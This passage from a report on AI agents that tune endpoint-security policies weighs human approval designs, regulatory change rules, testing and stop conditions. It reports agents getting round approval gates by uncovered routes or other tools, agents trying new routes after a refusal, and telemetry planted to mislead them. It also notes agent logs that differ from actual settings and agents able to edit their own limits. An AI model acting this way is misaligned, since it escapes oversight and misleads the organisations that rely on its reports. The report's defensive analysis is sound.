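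If one proposal in 40 is harmful, that is five of the 200 the agent makes in a five-day week. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful proposals misses one, while a hurried reviewer who catches 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, misses about four. Reviewing all 200 takes the careful reviewer more than 33 hours and the hurried one 3 hours 20 minutes.

Few organisations will pay for a careful review of every proposed change, so in practice they have to choose which ones to review carefully. The table assumes that a careful review takes ten minutes and that, of the 40 daily proposals, eight loosen a rule and four affect critical machines.

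| Design | Reviewer's time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 6 hours 40 minutes a day | The reviewer hurries, or urgent tightening waits |
| Approve the catalogue in advance | Up to 26 hours, once | The agent makes an approved change at the wrong time |
| Approve only loosening | 1 hour 20 minutes a day | A tightened rule stops legitimate work |
| Approve only changes to critical machines | 40 minutes a day | An intruder gets in through an ordinary laptop |
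| Allow a veto before each change | Between nothing and 6 hours 40 minutes a day | Nobody reads the message in time |

The 26 hours come from the catalogue in the Defender trials, which had 26 policies with up to three modes each. Three modes allow six possible moves, so there are at most 156 moves to review. That is about four days of reviewing every change, and the organisation has to do it only once. The reviewer can remove moves that are never acceptable, such as switching off a rule that has no substitute. But whether a rule can safely move from block to log-only depends on what else is protecting the machine that day, which nobody can settle in advance. Both rules that Claude's agent loosened in the trials were in an approved catalogue.

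If only loosening a rule requires approval, reviewers spend their time where other safeguards are weakest, since no user will complain about a loosened rule. The approver should preferably not be the person whose alerts would stop, given how the rule managers in *Alert Alchemy* judged their rules. This design also needs a strict definition of loosening that includes turning off a log-only rule, which doesn't reduce blocking but stops the logging.

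Requiring approval only for policy changes on critical machines takes little reviewer time, but it easily misses changes that expose the machines where an attack starts. If the agent loosens the credential-theft rule on laptops without approval, the accounts server is more exposed even though its own policy is the same, because an attacker could use credentials stolen from a laptop to log in to it.

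An organisation that uses a veto window has to decide whether a change takes effect when nobody responds. If it does, and the window is four hours, a change that the agent announces at 2 a.m. takes effect at 6 a.m., before most staff arrive. An attacker who can influence the agent's telemetry could trigger a change at that hour. A better rule would let a change that tightens detection go ahead if nobody objects, but cancel a change that loosens it unless someone approves it within the window.

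### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has written about a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent can read data without approval, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but unsatisfactory because the rule treats every change alike and leaves people "operating the system one click at a time".

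An approval rule can also fail to cover the change that matters. In an early failure, an agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but a logging service failed after the third. The agent should then have asked a person. Instead, it remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe and went ahead by a route that the approval rule did not cover.

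Microsoft later found and closed another gap, in which the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. A tuning agent could do the same if its requests to the policy console needed approval but it could also run scripts on the machines. A refusal can also lead an agent to try another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, describes one interviewee who refused several requests and watched the agent try another approach. An agent refused permission to switch a rule off might propose a broad exclusion instead, so the system has to compare the effects of requests as well as their wording.

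Microsoft is now building a separate guard that assesses each operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation. Low-risk actions with current evidence will go ahead, and the rest will wait for a person's approval. For example, a tuning agent could switch a rule to block mode on test laptops after 30 days of complete logs, but would have to ask before doing the same on a payroll server whose logs had a gap. The company says the guard is the least settled part of the design, and has not published results.

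### Other proposals for tiers

Researchers have proposed similar tiers but have done little testing so far. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sorts actions by where they take place. Under this scheme, an agent may change development systems freely, must notify someone about changes to systems used for final testing, and needs approval for changes to live ones. It may not delete anything on live systems. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and acknowledges that approval causes delay and fatigue.

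*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) sorts responses by their expected effect on the business. Analysts review high-impact responses, and the system carries out the others, starting with a trial run. Roy and Singh tested the reasoning on a small, made-up network of 50 nodes.

In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) use reversibility to decide which actions need human approval. Their system gathers data automatically, applies reversible containment after a second AI has checked the evidence, and leaves irreversible actions to a person. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the system cannot change anything without a human click, which contradicts letting it apply containment after only an AI check.

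The paper also reports that a full cycle from detection to human approval takes a median of 6.3 seconds. Its breakdown of that time ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it includes no time for a decision. If the analyst then took five minutes to decide, the cycle would last about 5 minutes 6 seconds.

Reversibility is a poor guide to which policy changes need human approval. A system that sets approval tiers by reversibility would probably let the agent switch off a detection rule without approval, because an administrator can switch it back on in a minute. But restoring the rule does not remove an intruder who got in while it was off. Such a system should therefore treat loosening a policy as irreversible.

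### What an approval request should contain

Approval is more useful when the request describes effects. A request to set a rule to mode 2 on the finance group is accurate, but few people could judge it. A useful request from a tuning agent might contain the following:

- **Difference:** The credential-theft rule changes from block to log-only. Attempts to read passwords from memory will succeed unless another control stops them, and one detection that relies on block events will stop working.
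- **Machines:** 212 computers in finance, including two servers.
- **Evidence:** The rule has blocked the payroll program 14 times since Tuesday. The program has a valid signature and failed in a test with the rule on.
- **End of the change:** The rule returns to block on Friday at 18:00.

With this information, an approver could notice that the payroll program runs on only three of the 212 computers. The approver should then be able to narrow the change, not just accept or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing software that offers the options to approve, edit or reject.

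Human reviewers need some explanation of a proposed policy change, but they should read the evidence first and the agent's own argument last, if at all. This order is especially important if an attacker has planted a false explanation in the telemetry. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic check reads, so that they cannot lead the check to a bad decision.

Approval also has to apply to the exact change the person saw. Podala Narasimha proposes binding it to a hash, a short code calculated from the requested action and its details. If the agent later changed "finance" to "all computers", the code would no longer match and the system would refuse the change. The approval would also expire, so the agent could not save it for later.

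A hash of the request alone would not detect a change in the group's membership. If an administrator added 500 machines to the finance group after the approval, the request would be unchanged and the hash would still match. The system should therefore include the list of machines in the hash, or ask for approval again if the list has grown.

### Delay and blame

The main argument against requiring approval is that machines remain exposed while a request waits. Suppose an AI system asks to close a gap at 5 p.m. and nobody reads the request until 9 a.m. If attackers able to use the gap arrive at random, once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during those 16 hours is 1.6%. If attackers are exploiting the gap widely and one arrives every ten hours on average, the chance is 80%. Waiting overnight is therefore reasonable for routine tightening but dangerous during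 an active campaign, when attackers can move through a network within minutes.

People can also stop automation that would have worked. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of credit card data from the US retailer Target. A detection tool found the attackers' malware, and the company's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned automatic deletion off. Many security teams reasonably avoid automatic action because false alarms would disrupt the business, but leaving the response to people works only if someone responds.

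Human approval can shift the blame for an error without making the error less likely. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analyst who closes a case is responsible for the decision even if the AI supplied wrong information. A reviewer with one minute per change would be responsible for mistakes that they had little chance of catching. Managers might see the reviewer's name in the records and believe that somebody had checked the change.

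Fear of blame can also distort decisions. Analysts who monitored other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forwarded too many alarms to be on the safe side. Approvers may refuse every request to loosen a policy if they expect blame for breaches, even when the change would get payroll running, or approve every request if they expect blame for outages.

Besides catching errors, a named approver gives the organisation someone with the authority to stop the agent and gives investigators someone to ask about a change. An organisation can also measure how much the approver catches, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmful proposal that the system will not deploy. If the approver accepts most of these, the organisation should send fewer requests, make them clearer or give the approver more time.

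## How a deployment is assessed

Card companies, regulators and governments have rules for changing security controls, so many organisations cannot decide entirely for themselves how much human approval a tuning agent needs. Auditors also expect records of who authorised a change and how it turned out. But an agent can produce flawless records of changes that weaken security, so an organisation also needs to test what the changes do.

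### Approving a catalogue once

The simplest way to fit an unattended agent into such rules is a standing approval, given once for the whole action catalogue. None of the four sets of rules in the table mentions tuning agents, so the last column is an inference from their wording, and an auditor could disagree.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Would a standing approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, requirement 5.3.5 | Businesses that handle card payments | Not for switching protection off |
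| CIP-010-5 | Operators of important parts of the North American power grid | Yes for authorisation, but every change also needs verification |
| DORA technical standard, Article 17 | Financial firms in the EU | Possibly, if an independent team gives the approval |
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-3 and CM-4 | US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers | Probably, except on the most sensitive systems |

The payment card rules leave the least room for unattended changes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, binds businesses through their contracts with banks and card companies. As Microsoft quotes it, requirement 5.3.5 bars users from disabling or altering anti-malware mechanisms unless management documents and authorises the change "on a case-by-case basis for a limited time period". AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* treats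 EDR as the anti-malware control, so the requirement probably applies when an agent switches off a detection rule on a payment server. A standing approval would not meet the case-by-case condition, and the changes in the Defender trials would not meet the time limit because they had no end date.

A company could argue that an agent is not a "user". It could also rely on the requirement's narrower stated objective, which is that unauthorised personnel cannot modify the mechanisms, according to WithPCI's *5.3.5 Anti-malware mechanisms cannot be disabled or altered by users*. PCI DSS lets a company meet an objective by its own method if the assessor is satisfied, so an approved catalogue might pass. The wording may also change, since the council invited comments on the standard in June and July 2026, as Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reported.

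Power grid rules come closest to explicitly allowing a standing approval. *CIP-010-5*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires utilities to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain security controls. Its examples include the configuration of malware prevention, security logging and alerting, so it would cover moving an ASR rule to log-only. The acceptable evidence includes records "authorizing systems to automate changes".

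Besides authorising a change, the utility must verify, as part of the change, that the altered controls still work properly. On high-impact systems, it must also test the change beforehand, except in defined emergencies, and document how any test environment differs from the live one. NERC accepts automatically generated evidence of verification, so a person need not do the checking. But a gate that only calculates game value would probably not meet the testing requirement, because the calculation does not exercise the controls.

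The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the new version in March. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the revised standards broaden change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration". A baseline is a recorded set of settings, and every deviation from it needs handling. That approach works better for servers that rarely change than for a policy that an agent edits every day. The new version becomes mandatory in 2028, but utilities can adopt it six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 26 May 2026, so utilities could first adopt the new version in late November.

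Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises an October report in which FERC staff described AI tools as increasingly embedded in regulated grid environments. Staff found that utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed the tools' access to systems and information. A utility with a tuning agent should therefore expect auditors to ask about the agent's account as well as the changes it makes.

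### Separating the approver from the agent

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 17 of one of its technical standards, published on EUR-Lex, covers all changes to "security parameters". It requires "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. The recital reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024) says this separation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. The recital also says changes carry risks "regardless of their scale", which leaves little room for exempting small policy edits.

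A tuning agent requests and implements changes. If its own gate also counts as the approver, one product performs all three tasks, often under one team's control. A bank could better defend this arrangement if a separate risk team approved the catalogue and controlled the gate's settings. Article 17 also requires the bank to identify a change's potential impact on existing security measures, and to have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one.

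Firms may approve emergency changes after making them, which suits urgent tightening of policies during an attack. A bank that classed 40 routine changes a day as emergencies would be evading the requirement for prior approval. Under *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, guidance from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, firms should get approval before a change goes live and test the rollback procedure. Smaller firms have a simplified regime, but Springlex's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) shows that they too must record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes.

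SP 800-53, maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the relevant part for cloud services that federal agencies use. Control CM-3 lets an organisation decide which types of change to control, then requires it to approve or reject proposed changes of those types. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* gives NIST's explanation of the control, which includes configuration settings, so endpoint policies are within scope. Because the organisation defines the types, it could plausibly approve a whole type in advance.

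CM-4 requires an analysis of a change's security effects "prior to change implementation". An analysis done when the catalogue was approved may be out of date by the time the agent uses an entry, so the gate would need to repeat the analysis for each change. On the most sensitive systems (FedRAMP Class D), automated mechanisms must "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received", which is hard to reconcile with unattended tuning.

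Another NIST control, CM-6, supports treating loosening differently from tightening. It requires settings that reflect "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", and approval for deviations from them. An agent that tightens a rule without breaking anything brings the system closer to the required state, but loosening a rule may create a deviation that somebody has to justify.

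The EU's AI Act is unlikely to add much. It treats AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only tunes EDR policies at a water company would therefore not be high-risk on that ground, but one that also controlled the pumps might be. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, covers AI in cyber defence but is voluntary, as are the US agencies' incident-response practices for AI agents.

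### What existing tests measure

Rules on change control can establish that an organisation tested a change, but not whether the test was any good. The best-known public tests of EDR products come from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue. Its testers imitate the techniques of real attack groups and publish what each product detected or blocked at each step. If a vendor changes the product's settings during the evaluation and detects something on a second attempt, MITRE marks that detection separately. This is a sensible way to compare products, but it treats changes of settings as exceptions, while a test of a tuning agent has to assess the changes the agent makes.

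Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives count false alarms, in which a product blocks harmless files, and run tampering tests, in which they try to disable the product as an intruder would. Both are useful for choosing an EDR, but a false-alarm count applies to the settings the laboratory used, which an agent may have changed by the following week. A tampering test also leaves out the agent, which is authorized to change the policy, so it misses the case where an intruder deceives the agent into switching a rule off instead of tampering with the product.

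Attack simulation is better suited to a changing policy, because a customer can repeat it after every change. Horizon3's NodeZero, the attacker in the Defender trials, is one such tool. The results can mislead when the same tool is used both to tune the policy and to assess it. Suppose a tool tries ten routes through a network, and real intruders use those ten and ten others. An agent that closes only the first ten would get a perfect score with half the routes still open. An assessor should therefore attack with a different tool, or at least with techniques that the agent never received as feedback.

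Tests of AI agents are less developed. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) write in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* that they know of no systematic benchmark for AI systems that coordinate several defensive tasks. Existing benchmarks each test a single task, such as extracting the signs of an attack from a report. Cai and colleagues have designed a broader one, SOC-bench, modelled on the ransomware attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Its five tasks are detecting the campaign early, examining the file systems, working out what the attackers stole, attributing the attack and recommending containment.

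SOC-bench is realistic in ways that matter for tuning. Its agents receive incomplete logs, delayed or false alerts and help-desk complaints, and must cite evidence for their conclusions. But all AI systems receive the same input, so their recommendations cannot alter what the attacker does next. A tuning agent's second decision depends on the effects of its first, which a recorded incident cannot reproduce.

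The benchmark also covers only the period of the attack, so an agent that would disrupt an ordinary working week could still score well, as in several of the trials of responding agents. Cai and colleagues score outcomes and ignore the steps that led to them, which is fair to a system that works differently from people. But the steps in a policy change can themselves do harm. An agent that switched a rule off at noon and back on at six would finish with the right settings but leave the machines exposed for six hours.

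Some surveys grade systems by autonomy instead of testing them. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels, from a model that only answers requests to one that plans, acts and learns continuously, and rates the highest level as very high risk and hard to audit. The survey correctly notes that most assurance methods assume short-lived systems with little autonomy, but the level alone is a poor guide to the risk of a particular deployment. A planning agent that can only tighten one rule on test laptops is surely less dangerous than a simple script that can switch off every rule in the company.

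### What a clean record proves

Vendors often offer a record without failures as evidence of safety. Horizon3, for example, reported more than 420 deployments in which the models never proposed a change outside the catalogue. Suppose each deployment independently has a probability p of such a failure. The probability of no failures in n deployments is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Setting the probability of a clean record to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 420, the bound is about 0.7%. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in 20.

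A rate of 0.7% may be acceptable for proposals that a gate will reject anyway. The same rate would be worrying for harmful changes that take effect, since an agent making 40 changes a day could then make about two harmful ones a week. The record of 420 deployments can't be used to set an upper limit on the rate of harmful changes that take effect, because it counts only proposals outside the catalogue.

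Showing that fewer than one change in 1,000 is harmful would take about 3,000 clean changes, or 75 days at 40 changes a day. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful would take more than two years at the same rate. The upper bound on the rate of harmful changes, 3/n after n clean changes, assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the organisation notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and it may notice a much smaller share of the failures caused by loosened rules.

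Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Suppose a tightened rule always breaks a certain payroll program, which one company in ten uses. A laboratory without the program will record no failures in 420 runs or in 4,200. The additional runs show that the result is repeatable in that laboratory but add no information about the companies that use the program.

The same problem arises in milder form when the runs come from several networks. If there are m runs on each, and ρ measures how alike the results on one network are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is

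n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 420 runs spread evenly over ten networks, m is 42 runs per network. If ρ is only 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 82 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.7% to about 3.6%. If all the runs on each network have the same outcome, they amount to ten trials, and the exact bound is 26%. In the May tests of Horizon3's system, 40 repeated runs with Claude Sonnet 4 all ended with the same game value, which is close to this extreme.

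An assessor should therefore count the networks an agent has run on before counting its runs, because results probably differ between networks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that defensive agents trained by trial and error can adjust firewall rules quickly but struggle with unfamiliar network configurations. It also reports that the systems in a 2016 US government hacking contest worked well within the contest's specifications but did not generalise to varied software and networks. Language models should adapt better than either, but an organisation would still be unwise to assume that an agent's record elsewhere applies to its own network.

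A clean record also does not show how the system will perform against an attacker who is trying to make it fail. The formula treats failures as random, but an intruder can keep changing a false log entry until it deceives the system. The rewritten emails that deceived an email assistant show how effective this can be. Results from ordinary operation and from deliberate deception need to be reported separately, because averaging them would hide the results from deception.

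### Shadow mode

No regulation or benchmark prescribes a complete assessment for a tuning agent. Some of the steps below are based on the rules or the trials, but their order and the numbers are inferences.

The safest place to start is shadow mode, where the agent reads live telemetry and proposes changes but cannot apply them. Microsoft tests new detectors for its autonomous layer similarly. The shadow period should include at least one month-end, preferably a quarter-end.

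Suppose the agent makes 40 proposals a day for 30 days, and eight a day would loosen a rule. Carefully reviewing all 240 loosening proposals takes 40 hours at ten minutes each. If none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful proposals is about 3/240, or 1.25%, which would still allow one harmful change every ten days. The uncertainty is larger if the agent keeps proposing the same few changes. Even so, 40 hours is a modest amount of time to spend finding out whether the agent often proposes harmful changes.

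Reviewers also need to look for changes that the agent should have proposed but did not. They could set up test machines with 20 known weaknesses, such as useful rules that are turned off, and count how many the agent finds. They could plant false explanations in the logs at the same time to learn whether an outsider could influence its proposals. The test with known weaknesses would have exposed Cisco's agent in Pair 4.

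In shadow mode, the agent proposes policy changes without applying them, so the test cannot show what happens after the first change. The agent keeps reading telemetry that doesn't reflect its earlier proposals, and its later ones may differ from those it would make in live use.

### A held-back group and repeated attacks

Once the agent starts making changes, the organisation needs a comparison group. It can form one by choosing machines at random within each department and leaving them under the old policy. Both groups receive the vendor's updates, so a change in Microsoft's autonomous layer should affect them alike. In the Defender trials, a comparison group would have made it much easier to distinguish the effects of the agent's changes from changes in the product's own behaviour.

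The organisation can compare broken programs, help-desk tickets and wrongful blocks between machines under the agent's policy and machines held back from it. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 held-back machines and 3% of 9,000 machines under the policy report a broken program in a month. If the reports are independent, the difference is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But one faulty update to a shared program could cause all of the reports, so somebody still has to look at the individual cases.

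Comparing machines the agent manages with machines held back from it works less well for security, because the two groups share accounts and servers. If the agent loosens the credential-theft rule on 9,000 machines, an intruder could steal a password from one of them and use it on a held-back machine. The attack would then harm both groups, so the difference between them would understate the damage. Staging attacks on two separate copies of the network avoids this problem, though neither copy will include everything on the real one. An organisation should also tighten rules on the held-back machines when urgent, rather than leave a known gap open for the experiment, and record when it does so.

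Comparing the two policies requires repeated attacks on each copy. Suppose the attacker reaches the accounts server in 50% of attacks under the old policy and 30% under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation needs about 90 attacks on each copy. If an attack takes an hour and a half, 180 attacks take more than 11 days of continuous testing, or less if several copies run in parallel. Detecting a change from 80% to 20% would take only about ten attacks on each copy. Attack tests are therefore practical for catching serious mistakes, but no organisation could run 180 attacks after every change if it makes 40 changes a day.

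NERC's requirement to verify altered controls suggests a smaller check for routine changes. After an agent changes the credential-theft rule, software could make a harmless attempt to read LSASS memory on a few machines and confirm that the rule responds as intended. Larger attack tests could then run weekly on the accumulated changes. For all but its least sensitive class, FedRAMP's version of CM-4 similarly requires the organisation to check after a change that the affected controls operate as intended.

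### Counting loosened rules

Attack tests give noisy results, but settings are easy to count. A useful measure is loosened machine-hours, the number of machines on which a rule has been weakened multiplied by the hours it stays that way. If an agent moves one rule to log-only on 212 machines for three days, the total is 15,264 loosened machine-hours. The count should include new exclusions, suppressed alerts and rules switched from log-only to off. It should also give more weight to important rules, since losing the credential-theft rule for an hour is worse than losing a rule that seldom matters.

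This measure shows exposure rather than actual harm, and some loosening is justified. But the organisation can use it without waiting for an attack. If the total rises every week while nobody reports broken programs, the agent is probably weakening protection without good reason.

The figures should come from the machines rather than the agent's log, because the two can differ, as they may have over LSA protection in Claude's Pair 1 trial. CIP-010-5 requires utilities to monitor high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days. An agent that makes 40 changes a day would make 1,400 in that time, so comparing the actual and recorded settings daily is more appropriate.

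### Rollback drills and stop conditions

A rollback feature needs to be tested, because having one doesn't show that it works. The Maltese regulator expects financial firms to test theirs. A realistic drill would include an offline machine, an unreachable console and a restriction that the vendor's autonomous layer has added since the change. The organisation should measure how long it takes for every machine to return to the earlier policy, and check that the rollback did not release a contained account.

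The drill may show that the earlier policy no longer exists. A FedRAMP control requires organisations to keep previous configurations for rollback, but lets them choose how many. If every change creates a new version and the agent makes 40 changes a day, ten versions cover only six hours. Going back 14 days, the median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases, would require 560 versions. Storing them is easy, but working out which change let the intruder in is harder, so each version needs to be stored with the evidence and reason for the change.

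The organisation should write its stop conditions before the agent goes live and people get used to the time it saves. Article 17 of the DORA standard requires procedures and responsibilities for aborting changes but does not specify when to abort. The table lists some possible conditions, all inferred from failures in the trials and incidents.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A machine's settings differ from the agent's record | Stop all changes until somebody finds the cause |
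| Loosened machine-hours exceed the weekly limit | Stop loosening, but let tightening continue |
| An essential program fails on the first machines to receive a change | Reverse the change and stop further tightening |
| Telemetry from a group of machines falls sharply | Stop changes to that group and check its sensors |
| The agent accepts a planted false explanation | Return to shadow mode |
| The vendor replaces the language model or adds to the catalogue | Return to shadow mode |

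The last condition will annoy vendors, who replace their models several times a year. A full quarter in shadow mode after every update would leave the agent unable to make live changes for much of the time. The old model's clean record should not count towards the new one's, but a shorter repeat is probably enough if the organisation has kept its planted entries, known weaknesses and attack tests, because it can run the same set on the new model and compare the results.

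Software outside the agent's control has to enforce these conditions, because an agent that can edit its own limits may change one that gets in the way of its task. Stopping the agent also leaves nobody tuning the policy, so the organisation needs to name someone to take over and tell them as soon as the agent stops. Otherwise the agent's last settings will stay in force, including any rule it had just loosened.
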